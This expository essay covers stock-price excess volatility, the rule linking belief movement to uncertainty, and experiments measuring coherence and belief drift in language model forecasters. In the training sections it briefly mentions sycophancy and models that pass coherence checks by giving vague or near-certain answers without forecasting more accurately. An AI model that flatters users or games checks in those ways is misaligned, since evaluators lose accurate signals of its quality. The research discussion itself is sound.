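For example, suppose a stock will turn out to be worth either $80 or $120, with equal chances. Investors with no information about which it will be should pay $100. Those with a clue that is right three times in four should pay $90 or $110, and those who know the answer should pay $80 or $120. Better information makes the price vary more, but no amount of information can justify prices that swing between $60 and $140.

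Shiller tested the bound on two sets of American stock prices after removing inflation and long-run growth: the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979, and the thirty companies that made up the Dow Jones Industrial Average in 1928. He didn't know the dividends after 1979, so he used the average price over the whole period as the final value of *p*\*. This makes almost no difference to the earliest years of the longer series. A similar argument limits how much prices can change from year to year, given how much dividends vary.

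| Standard deviation | Standard and Poor's, 1871–1979 | Dow Jones, 1928–1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50.12 | 355.9 |
| Limit (*p*\*) | 8.97 | 26.80 |
| Yearly change in price | 25.24 | 239.5 |
| Limit for yearly change | 4.78 | 32.56 |

Prices varied between five and thirteen times as much as the model allows. Even the Great Depression hardly affected *p*\*. Dividends on the Standard and Poor's index were substantially below their long-run trend, by 10% to 25%, only in 1933, 1934, 1935 and 1938. Four bad years make little difference to a sum over many decades, so Shiller concludes that later dividends could not justify the crash of 1929 to 1932.

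### Replies to Shiller

One statistical reply is that Shiller's calculation assumes dividends fluctuate around a steady trend. If changes in dividends are instead permanent, a company that raises its dividend by 10% is expected to pay 10% more forever, and the right price rises by 10% at once. But *p*\* is an average over decades of dividends, so it can look smooth over a century of data even if the price was right every day. The variance over all time then isn't finite, and the bound need not hold in a sample.

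Cochrane reports that economists dealt with this problem by studying the ratio of prices to dividends, which is more stable. This ratio is much less likely to violate the variance bound, and Cochrane's estimate of the bound was well above the observed variance. But prices still fail a related test. When prices are high compared with dividends, dividends should later grow unusually fast, and they generally don't grow fast enough.

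Another reply is that the return investors require may change. If dividends grow at a rate *g* and investors require a return *r*, the right price is the dividend divided by *r* − *g*. When the difference is 5%, a stock should cost 20 times its dividend. If investors then accept a return two percentage points lower, it should cost 33 times its dividend, a rise of two thirds without any news about dividends.

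Shiller considered this possibility and calculated how much the required return would have to vary. For the Standard and Poor's index, the required return would need a standard deviation of at least 4.4 percentage points, so it would normally range from about −4% to 13.5%. Shiller thought this was far too much. Cochrane, using a somewhat different measure, found a similar figure of about five points but judged it compatible with fairly standard economic models.

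More data may not resolve the disagreement, because nobody can observe the return that investors require. Any test of whether prices are right must also assume a model of this return. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Cochrane shows that some pattern of required returns can explain any history of prices. For example, discounting a stock's dividends at the returns it went on to earn always gives exactly the observed price. A failed volatility test therefore shows only that a particular model of required returns is incomplete.

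Critics of the market attribute the rest to fads, meaning waves of irrational optimism and pessimism. Cochrane thinks the models are more likely to be missing real changes in investment opportunities, partly because the variables that predict returns are related to the business cycle. But he concedes that neither side will ever have scientific evidence that the other is wrong.

Cochrane also shows that excess volatility and predictable returns are two descriptions of the same facts. If high prices are not followed by enough dividend growth, they must be followed by low returns. Shiller's data fit this, since high prices tended to fall. The level of the Standard and Poor's index predicted about 9% of the variance in the following year's unexpected price change. This suggests a possible trade, but a risky one, because the other 91% of the variance remained unpredictable.

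### How large errors can escape notice

Summers calculates that large errors in market prices would be hard to detect from returns alone. In his example, the market's typical error is nearly 30% of its true value, and half of any error disappears in about three years. Because errors shrink over time, a month of high returns should be followed by slightly lower returns on average. But the expected correlation between one month's return and the next is only −0.008, which would be hard to detect because chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.04 in either direction in fifty years of monthly data.

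The effect of chance shrinks only with the square root of the number of months of data. It would take just over 5,000 years of data to have an even chance of detecting the pricing errors, even though they, rather than news, would cause three quarters of the variance in returns over that period.

Knowing the market's true value would help surprisingly little. When the market is 28% too low, its expected gain for the next month is 0.56 percentage points higher than usual, but monthly returns typically vary by about 6%. Even if the error never shrank, the accumulated extra expected gain would take 38 years to reach twice the typical random variation over the same period. A fund manager who discovered the error might lose all their clients before being able to show they were right.

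That prices react quickly to news is also weak evidence that they are right. In Summers's example, the market responds immediately and correctly to all news about companies, but prices also contain a separate error. The example shows that large errors could go unnoticed, not that they exist. But Summers also cites Kenneth French and Richard Roll's finding that prices move much more when the market is open than over similar periods when it is closed, which suggests that trading itself produces some of the movement.

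Anghel and Caraiani, in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, repeated Shiller's analysis for 1963 to 2018 and found that the excess volatility puzzle remained strong, though a third smaller than in Shiller's period. Economists still disagree about the cause. In a 2011 article quoted in *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Farmer, Nourry and Venditti, 2012), Cochrane attributes most of the puzzles to "discount-rate variation we do not understand".

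Their own explanation is that people cannot insure themselves against the state of the market at the time they are born, so booms and crashes can happen even if everyone is rational. Behavioural economists no longer use "fads" just as a name for price movements that other theories don't explain. For example, *Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume* (Barberis, 2018) reviews models in which investors extrapolate from the past. Economists disagree much less about "no free lunch". Even Summers accepts that it is extremely difficult to beat the market using public information.

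### Movement and uncertainty in yes-or-no claims

The debate about stocks is hard to resolve because stocks never settle and nobody can observe their true value. Forecasts of yes-or-no claims avoid both problems, because each probability lies between 0 and 1 and moves to one or the other when the claim settles. If the claim settles soon, the returns that investors require also hardly matter.

For these forecasts, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves a rule for how much a rational forecaster should change its mind. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability *p*, and measures uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the forecaster has the martingale property, its expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in its uncertainty. For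 a claim that starts at probability *p*₀ and eventually settles, the expected total movement is therefore *p*₀(1 − *p*₀).

The probability that two fair coins will both land heads starts at 25%, then rises to 50% or falls to zero after the first toss.

| Tosses | Probability over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
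| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which is also the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. The rule doesn't depend on how the news arrives, so a forecaster that learned both results at once would have the same average movement.

A forecaster shows excess movement if its forecasts move more than this on average. Augenblick and Rabin find that excess movement can result from overreacting to news or from giving too little weight to prior beliefs. Underreacting to news has the opposite effect. Testing for excess movement doesn't require knowing what news the forecaster received or what it should have concluded, so the test can also be used on language models.

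### The trade against excess movement

The rule follows from an identity that also describes a bet. When the probability changes from *p* to *q*, the movement is (*q* − *p*)² and the reduction in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*). If one multiplies everything out, the difference between them is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (1 − 2*p*)(*q* − *p*).

The right-hand side is the profit of a trader that holds 1 − 2*p* shares in the claim while its price moves from *p* to *q*. If the forecaster has the martingale property, the average of *q* is *p*, so the trader's average profit is zero and expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty.

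Now add up all the changes until the claim settles. Each day's final uncertainty is the next day's initial uncertainty, so everything cancels except the uncertainty at the start, *p*₀(1 − *p*₀), and at the end, which is zero. Therefore

total movement − *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) = the trader's total profit.

This is true for every possible path, not just on average. The trader buys when the price is below 50 cents and sells when it is above, trading more the further the price is from 50 cents. In effect, it bets that the forecast will move back towards 50%.

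Suppose a claim starts at 50%, rises to 90%, falls to 10%, and then turns out to be true. A negative number of shares means shares sold.

| Price | Shares held | Next price | Squared change | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Total | | | 1.61 | 1.36 |

The movement is 1.61 and the initial uncertainty is 0.25. The difference is 1.36, exactly the trader's profit.

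A single path like this one doesn't prove the forecaster made a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a rational forecaster starts at 50%, the forecaster's movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. They suspect the true threshold is closer to 1.31, but have not proved it. Very low movement on a single claim is even weaker evidence of a mistake. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a serious blunder. Each day without a blunder raises the probability of victory slightly, so if the politician wins, the total movement is close to zero, even though every forecast was right.

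The trader can exploit excess movement that persists across many claims. Suppose a forecaster starts every claim at 50% and moves to 80% after some encouraging news, but only 60% of the claims that move to 80% turn out to be true. The trader does nothing at 50 cents and sells 0.6 shares at 80 cents. It loses 12 cents if the claim is true and gains 48 cents if it is false, for an average profit of 12 cents per claim. If 80% of these claims were true, it would break even.

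If the trader sells 0.6 shares for every dollar it has, it more than doubles its money over ten claims of which six are true. It therefore exploits the forecaster, as the trader in the rain example did.

The same approach works more generally because the trader's losses are limited. Movement cannot be negative, so by the identity the trader loses at most *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) on a claim, which is never more than 25 cents. Suppose the claims settle one after another, each with a limited number of price changes, and the average excess movement stays above some positive amount. Then a trader that stakes a small enough share of its money each time will exploit the forecaster. Its trades also vary continuously with the price, so it is among the traders a logical inductor has to withstand.

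### Why the trade is not safe for stocks

A trader who bets against excess movement in stocks does not have this protection. A stock that seems too expensive at $100 can rise to $200 and then to $400, and it may never settle at a value that proves the trader right.

Augenblick and Rabin show that the problem does not come only from traders' limited money. If a quantity could turn out to be extremely large or small, a rational estimate of its value can follow practically any path. Suppose today's estimate is 0.99. Tomorrow, with a chance of slightly less than one in ten billion, the quantity will be revealed to be ten billion, and otherwise the estimate will be 0.01. The average of tomorrow's possible estimates is 0.99, as the martingale property requires, but the estimate will almost certainly fall to 0.01. If there is then a similar chance of a huge negative value, the estimate will almost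 certainly rise back to 0.99. It could go up and down like this a hundred times without the forecaster making a mistake.

A trader that bet on each fall would nearly always make 98 cents, but with a tiny risk of losing ten billion dollars. This doesn't count as exploitation, because the possible loss is so much larger than the gains. Judging whether the estimate moves too much requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster is about the quantity. For a yes-or-no claim, the probability itself shows that uncertainty.

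Investors may similarly have feared disasters that never happened. Shiller doubted this explanation, because the feared dividend cuts would have had to be many times larger than those of the Great Depression. But he acknowledged that a century of data without such a disaster cannot prove that the fear was unreasonable.

### Movement in real forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin tested their rule on three sets of real forecasts. The first came from more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The movement in their forecasts was 20% greater than the reduction in their uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so excess movement seems to be a fairly stable personal trait.

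Random errors in how people report their beliefs also add movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to produce an excess of 20%. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulation, the reports of someone who thought an event had a 50% chance would have to span nearly 50 percentage points.

The second set came from an algorithm that estimates each team's chance of winning during baseball games. Its estimates moved slightly too little. The third set consisted of prices for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange. After Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes that looked like noise from individual transactions, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal.

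We would expect this if traders remove excess movement where they can safely bet against it. Sports bets settle quickly, and anyone who noticed that Betfair's prices moved too much could make the trade described above. Nobody could profit in this way from the geopolitical forecasters' reported beliefs. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because geopolitics and sport differ in many other ways.

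A forecaster can pass the test without knowing much. It can ignore some of the news, provided that it reacts correctly to the rest, or even ignore all of it. If it gives every claim 50% until the claim settles, its probability changes once, by 0.5, whether the claim is true or false. The movement is 0.25, equal to the initial uncertainty, so there is no excess movement on any claim, whatever share of the claims are true. The trader behind the test holds no shares at a price of 50 cents, so it can neither win nor lose. But the forecasts are uninformative, and if most of the claims are true, a trader that keeps buying will exploit these forecasts, as it did the constant 50% forecasts of rain.

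## Experiments on language models: coherent forecasts and accurate forecasts

The test for excess movement compares a forecaster's probabilities over time. A researcher can also look for contradictions at a single moment by asking about several related claims. Language models suit this test because the researcher can ask each question in a separate conversation, where the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another.

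Models often contradict themselves, and the ones that do so least tend to be the most accurate. Theory doesn't guarantee this, since a coherent forecaster can be badly wrong. If something else causes both coherence and accuracy, training a model to be coherent might not make it more accurate.

### Computing the best Dutch book

Andrews and Sarkar asked models to forecast a stock's return on the next trading day. They divided returns by the stock's typical daily movement and sorted them into four ranges: a large fall (below −1), a small fall (−1 to 0), a small rise (0 to 1) and a large rise (1 or more). Alone or combined, these ranges give 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "a small fall or a small rise".

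A trader can buy or sell shares in any of these events at the model's probabilities. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's probability for event *i*, let *b*ᵢ be the number of shares the trader buys (negative if it sells), and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The trader's profit is

*b*₁(*x*₁ − *p*₁) + *b*₂(*x*₂ − *p*₂) + … + *b*₁₄(*x*₁₄ − *p*₁₄).

The return must fall in one of the four ranges, so any set of bets has only four possible profits. The smallest of the four is the guaranteed profit, and the trader looks for the bets that make it as large as possible while trading at most one share in total. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. If the largest guaranteed profit is zero, the forecasts are coherent.

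In one particularly incoherent case, the model's probabilities were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for "a small fall or a small rise". The first two sum to only 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a share in each of the single ranges for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a share in the combination for 27.22 cents. If the return falls in either range, the trader collects and owes a third of a dollar. Otherwise, it collects and owes nothing, so it keeps the 1.11-cent difference in every case.

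The nearest coherent forecast is also 1.11 percentage points away. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by that amount makes them add up. The guaranteed profit always equals this distance, which can be shown by letting an opponent choose the outcome, perhaps by lottery. Any lottery over the four ranges gives the 14 events coherent probabilities. If the opponent had to announce the lottery first, the trader would bet everything on the event whose probability in the lottery differed most from the model's, and would earn that difference on average. The opponent would therefore choose the lottery that made the largest difference as small as possible, which is the nearest coherent forecast. By the minimax theorem, the trader can secure the same amount when it bets first, and so can earn at least that much whatever the outcome.

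The method becomes harder to apply as the number of claims grows. Forecasts for four days have 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes, and each further day multiplies that number by four. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking the coherence of a large set of logically related claims is NP-complete in general, so no fast method is known. In practice, a test can show that a model is coherent only on the claims the researcher included.

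### Fifteen models and 100 stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. They gave the models the previous 60 daily returns but usually not the company's name. They collected 365,100 forecasts from 15 models across many versions of the questions.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that the researchers used for most of the further experiments. A trader could make an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per share against it, and at least 1 cent in six of the 100 cases. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, against which the average guaranteed profit was 19.9 cents per share.

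Incoherence varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by incoherence and by Brier score still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (where 1 means identical rankings).

The Brier scores are close together partly because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If the scaled returns followed a normal distribution, someone who used each range's long-run frequency as its probability every day would expect a score of about 0.205. Some models scored above this and others below. Hardly any model could gain much from superior knowledge, so the study mainly compares how much accuracy models lose through avoidable errors.

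### What makes the same model more or less coherent

In further experiments, the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar added a remark from the user that should make no difference, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven remarks they tried made the forecasts less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The two most harmful were a guess of around 70% from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting and an expression of optimism about the stock.

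The guess probably makes the model's answers so inconsistent because it accompanies every question. If the model moves towards 70% both when asked whether the stock will rise and when asked whether it will fall, the two answers sum to more than 100%.

Useful information did not reliably help either. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but naming the company made them less coherent, and adding a news headline reduced coherence further. Detailed instructions to start from the past frequencies and then apply judgment also made the forecasts much less coherent. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. The contradictions therefore came mostly from how the model consistently answered each question.

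More closely related questions give the model more opportunities to contradict itself. When Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed but chose events with more logical connections between them, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.1 cents per share for forecasts about two stocks and by 0.2 cents for forecasts about two days.

Asking all 14 questions in one conversation almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. The model may just have used arithmetic to make its probabilities consistent. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) warns that a model can do this when it sees all the possible answers together, and that one can then no longer tell whether its separate judgments agree. Coherent answers may still be an improvement for users, but evaluators learn more by asking the questions separately.

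The test also works on claims that nobody can settle yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per share.

### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

Researchers first became interested in such tests as a way to check systems that may be too capable for any available judge to grade. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed looking for logical contradictions in the output of these systems. They applied the idea to game-playing programs stronger than any human and to forecasts by GPT-4. The forecasts failed even simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 100%.

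In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) then tested whether such contradictions predict a model's accuracy. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions had known answers, but the events happened after the models' training data ended. From these questions, they created sets of related questions for ten consistency checks. The forecasters were based on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

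Their measure of incoherence is also a trader's guaranteed profit, but in a market where the price moves as the trader buys. Contradictions score higher when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. A claim given 50% and its negation given 60% score about 0.01, which the study used as the threshold for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites.

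The table gives the correlation between incoherence and Brier score across forecasters for some of the checks. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Requirement | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P has the same probability when reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
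| Or | "P or Q" is at least as probable as P or Q alone, and no more than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, the models that did better on the negation check were, if anything, less accurate. One possible reason is that a forecaster can pass this check by being vague. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It would pass seven of the ten checks, failing only the last three in the table before the total. For example, it fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% does not equal 50%. On the news questions, these three checks had the strongest correlations with accuracy,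 though the "but" check was a poor guide to accuracy on the questions from forecasting sites.

The study covers few forecasters, many of them built on the same models, so the individual correlations are uncertain. But together with the results on stocks, it is good evidence that coherence and accuracy tend to be correlated in models not specifically trained to be coherent.

### Why coherence and accuracy go together

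Part of the link between coherence and accuracy is mathematical. Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. If a trader can guarantee a profit of *d* per share on 14 forecasts, then moving to the closest coherent forecast (the one with the smallest mean squared change) is certain to improve the Brier score by between *d*²/14 and *d*². At 20 cents per share, roughly the figure for Mistral Small 3.2, the improvement is between 0.003 and 0.04. Brier scores in the study ranged over only 0.019, so incoherence alone could account for much of the difference between the worst models and the rest. At 1 cent per share, however, the improvement is at most 0.0001, so the link must have another cause among the more coherent models.

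Accuracy and coherence are most likely correlated because errors that vary from question to question reduce both. If an irrelevant remark leads a model to overestimate the probability of an event but not that of its complement, the model becomes less accurate and less coherent. An error that affects all the answers consistently, such as a belief that a stock is much more volatile than it is, makes the model less accurate but does not make it contradict itself. If models differ mainly in how erratic they are, the most coherent will also be the most accurate. This would explain why the correlation was so high for stock returns, where knowledge gives little advantage, and generally lower for news events, where some models know or understand more than others.

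A more capable model presumably makes fewer erratic errors, so general ability may be a common cause of coherence and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues provide a rough test by comparing the forecasters' Brier scores with the underlying models' error rates on MMLU, a standard exam for language models. The correlation was 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions, a little lower than the correlations between Brier scores and incoherence over all ten checks. Coherence may therefore provide information about forecasting accuracy that exam results do not, but the differences are small and an exam is an imperfect measure of ability.

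Memory is another possible common cause. In the stock study, the training data of several models extended past the dates they had to forecast. A model that remembered what happened would be both accurate and perfectly coherent. Memory is unlikely to explain much, because even the best Brier score was only slightly better than the score from forecasting long-run frequencies.

Coherence and accuracy do not always go together. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) measured a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions in several ways, including asking the model directly and asking the same question 16 times to count how often the answers agreed. It then compared the model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on easier versions that supplied the first step. For example, a model should be at least as confident when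 asked where Steven Spielberg, the director of *Jaws*, was born as when asked only where the director of *Jaws* was born.

Confidence based on repeated answers broke this rule on 31% of questions, compared with only 4.9% for stated confidence. But the model's stated confidence was almost always near 100%, whether or not its answer was right. The typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 78 percentage points, compared with 25 for confidence based on repeated answers. Stated confidence therefore looked more coherent but was much less accurate. The problem showed up in a different check, where the model's stated confidence in competing answers to the same question added up to about 600% on average.

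*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between what models say and what they do. In a simulated prediction market, models often bet against their confident predictions, and some stronger and better calibrated models were less consistent than weaker ones.

### Correcting forecasts to remove arbitrage

If incoherence caused most of a model's inaccuracy, removing it should make the forecasts noticeably better. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that corrects the forecasts of GPT-4o mini. To answer a question, the program generates a related one, such as its negation, and gets the model's forecasts for both. It then computes the coherent probabilities that a trader would move the market to, and returns the new probability for the original question. It can also repeat the process on the corrected forecasts.

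The corrected forecasts did better on the checks that the program used, and better still after several rounds. But they were not reliably better on other checks or reliably more accurate.

This is consistent with the theorem that coherence improves the Brier score, because the theorem only guarantees a better average over all the forecasts corrected together. Suppose a model gives a claim 50% and its negation 60%. The correction changes these to about 45% and 55%, which improves the pair's average Brier score by 0.0025 whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, however, its own score worsens from 0.25 to 0.30. The program returns only the claim's probability, so the guarantee does not apply, and even the guaranteed gain would have been hard to detect.

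The experiment used one small model and only a few checks, because repeated corrections require many queries. Even so, it shows that a forecaster can become more coherent on the tested questions without becoming more accurate. If a developer selected models by these tests, the correlation between coherence and accuracy that made the tests useful could disappear.

### Training for coherence

Ordinary training does little to make a language model coherent. Dragonevskiy shows this with a simple model of text. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it produce 60% of the formal texts but only 40% of the informal ones. A language model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% when the question is formal and 40% when it is informal. A trader can then buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents and sell it for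 60 cents, for a certain profit of 20 cents. Training on more text of the same kind will not change these probabilities.

A person can phrase a question in any style, and the choice of style is not evidence of whether the claim is true, even if the model is right to treat it as evidence about the writer. Something other than style must lead the model to give the same answer both times.

Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. The penalty can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and it changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, which makes it convenient for training. Andrews also suggests asking the same question in several wordings and treating any differences between the answers as incoherence. A second model could search for questions on which the first contradicts itself. The penalty would be only one part of training, since a coherent model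 could still have terrible beliefs.

An example shows how much the penalty leaves undetermined. Suppose an event has a true probability of 30%, and a model gives it 45% but correctly gives its complement 70%. The last column of the table gives the model's expected Brier score minus the expected score for stating the true probabilities.

| | Event | Complement | Sure profit per share | Excess Brier score |
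|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 70% | 7.5 cents | 0.011 |
| Both answers adjusted equally | 37.5% | 62.5% | none | 0.006 |
| Complement changed to fit the event | 45% | 55% | none | 0.023 |
| 50% for everything | 50% | 50% | none | 0.040 |

All three changes remove the Dutch book. The first halves the excess error, the second doubles it by changing the answer that was right, and the third increases it even more. The penalty is zero in all three cases, so it cannot steer the model towards the best one.

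Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many faults in language models are failures of consistency and that developers should train against them directly. One example is sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They too warn that a model may learn to avoid contradiction by giving cautious and unhelpful answers. They therefore recommend maximising a sum,

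score on known answers or rewards + λ × consistency score,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Even the intended effect isn't certain. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models built to study such faults.

In the most direct test so far of coherence as a training signal, Dragonevskiy trained models against a trader that looks for Dutch books. The training reduced the profit the trader could make from negations about a hundredfold, and the improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern not covered in training. But in half the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term, which ties the model's confidence to the truth, solved this problem without reducing accuracy on the test tasks.

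However, the training did not stop models from making up facts. When Dragonevskiy applied the method to a larger model with 7 billion parameters, incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model was also almost completely certain on most questions. Some of its apparent coherence was therefore the kind Matta and colleagues found, in which a model avoids contradictions on some checks by always giving probabilities near 0% or 100%. The experiments used small models, so they don't show what would happen with the largest ones.

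Training for accuracy has improved coherence, but unevenly. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and good Brier scores, but not coherence. The model became more accurate and better calibrated. Its average incoherence also fell by 15% on the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues, using questions about events up to 2028.

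| Check | Incoherence before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The model did worse on the negation check after training. Its score before training was what a forecaster would get by giving a claim a probability of 50% and its negation 70%. After training, its score was equivalent to giving them 50% and 74%. Nearly all the training questions asked for a short written answer, most often a name or a place, and only about 2,000 were yes-or-no questions, which may be why the model did not learn to treat a claim and its negation consistently.

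Training on human preferences has also moved coherence and accuracy in different directions. Matta and colleagues compared a model with a version further trained on human preferences and found that the training slightly improved calibration but increased inconsistency on two-step questions by 15%. After the training, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In contrast, asking a model to reason step by step reduced both its calibration error, by 22%, and its inconsistency on two-step questions, by 41%. Both comparisons used only 200 questions per task, the first with a single pair of models and the second with a single model.

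Together, the experiments suggest that coherence would correlate less with accuracy if developers trained models on coherence alone. In existing models, coherence is mostly a by-product of answering questions carefully, so it helps identify the models that do. But a model trained to pass coherence checks can pass them without answering carefully, as several of the models above did. Coherence is a more reliable sign of accuracy when training also rewards correct answers and the evaluator uses checks that were not part of the training. Paleka and colleagues' correction program shows why separate checks matter. Its forecasts improved on the checks it used, but not reliably on others.

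## Experiments on language models: how stated beliefs move

A language model's stated beliefs may be consistent with one another at any one moment but still change in predictable ways. Researchers have started to test for this fault. In one study, models that reasoned without new evidence moved further towards their existing beliefs. In another, models given new data moved too far towards what the data suggested.

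### The Martingale Score

A forecaster with the martingale property does not expect its probability to rise or fall on average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test that needs no correct answers. They record a model's probability *b* for many claims, record the change Δ*b* after the next step of reasoning, and fit the line

Δ*b* = *M* × *b* + constant.

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. Suppose claims that start at 80% rise to 83% on average, and claims that start at 20% fall to 17%. The changes differ by 6 points and the starting probabilities by 60, so the score is 0.1. A positive score means that the model's probabilities tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that high probabilities tend to fall and low ones to rise.

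The score also describes a bet. Multiplied by the variance of *b*, it equals the average profit of a trader that buys claims priced above the model's average and sells those priced below it, trading more the further the price is from the average. The trader that profits from excess movement does the reverse, selling above 50 cents and buying below. If the model's probabilities average 50%, then

average excess movement = −2 × *M* × variance of *b*.

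A negative score therefore goes with too much movement and a positive score with too little.

### Six models thinking aloud

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The opinion questions came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. For the third kind, the model had to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given the abstract and the reviewers' comments.

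Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself, under three prompts: one with no special instructions, one with instructions to question its opinion, and one with instructions to argue only for what it already believed. This gives 54 settings for each method. The averages below keep the signs of the scores.

| Questions | Chain of thought: positive scores | Average | Debate: positive scores | Average |
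|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 |
| Opinions | 18 of 18 | 0.102 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 |
| Paper reviews | 15 of 18 | 0.057 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three exceptions were all paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to stick to its belief. This is odd, because that prompt should have produced the most drift. None of the negative scores for debates about forecasts was statistically significant. Telling a model to question its opinion hardly helped overall.

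Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so small scores can compound. At 0.037 per step, a 60-point gap between two claims grows to about 72 points after five steps.

In forecasting, settings with more drift had worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. Even the models that drifted least did little better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The link remained after He and colleagues controlled for the model, prompt and reasoning method, but it is only a correlation across a limited number of settings.

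Drift can also improve a forecast. If 80% of the claims that a model first puts at 70% are true, reasoning that raises those estimates to 80% makes the model more accurate but also raises its Martingale Score. On average, reasoning moved the models slightly closer to the truth. For paper reviews, He and colleagues did not show a link between the score and accuracy, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a measure of the truth. The opinions have no agreed answers, so nobody can check whether the larger drift on them did harm.

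Another weakness is that the models did not state their own probabilities. Instead, GPT-4o read their reasoning and, as an independent observer, gave its own estimate after each step of how likely the claim was. The belief scores may therefore partly reflect how persuasive GPT-4o found the arguments. However, its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two people who rated about 20 problems each, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72.

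### How noise imitates overreaction

Any such measurement of a belief contains errors, which distort both the Martingale Score and the test for excess movement. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise alone can make a perfectly rational forecaster appear to overreact.

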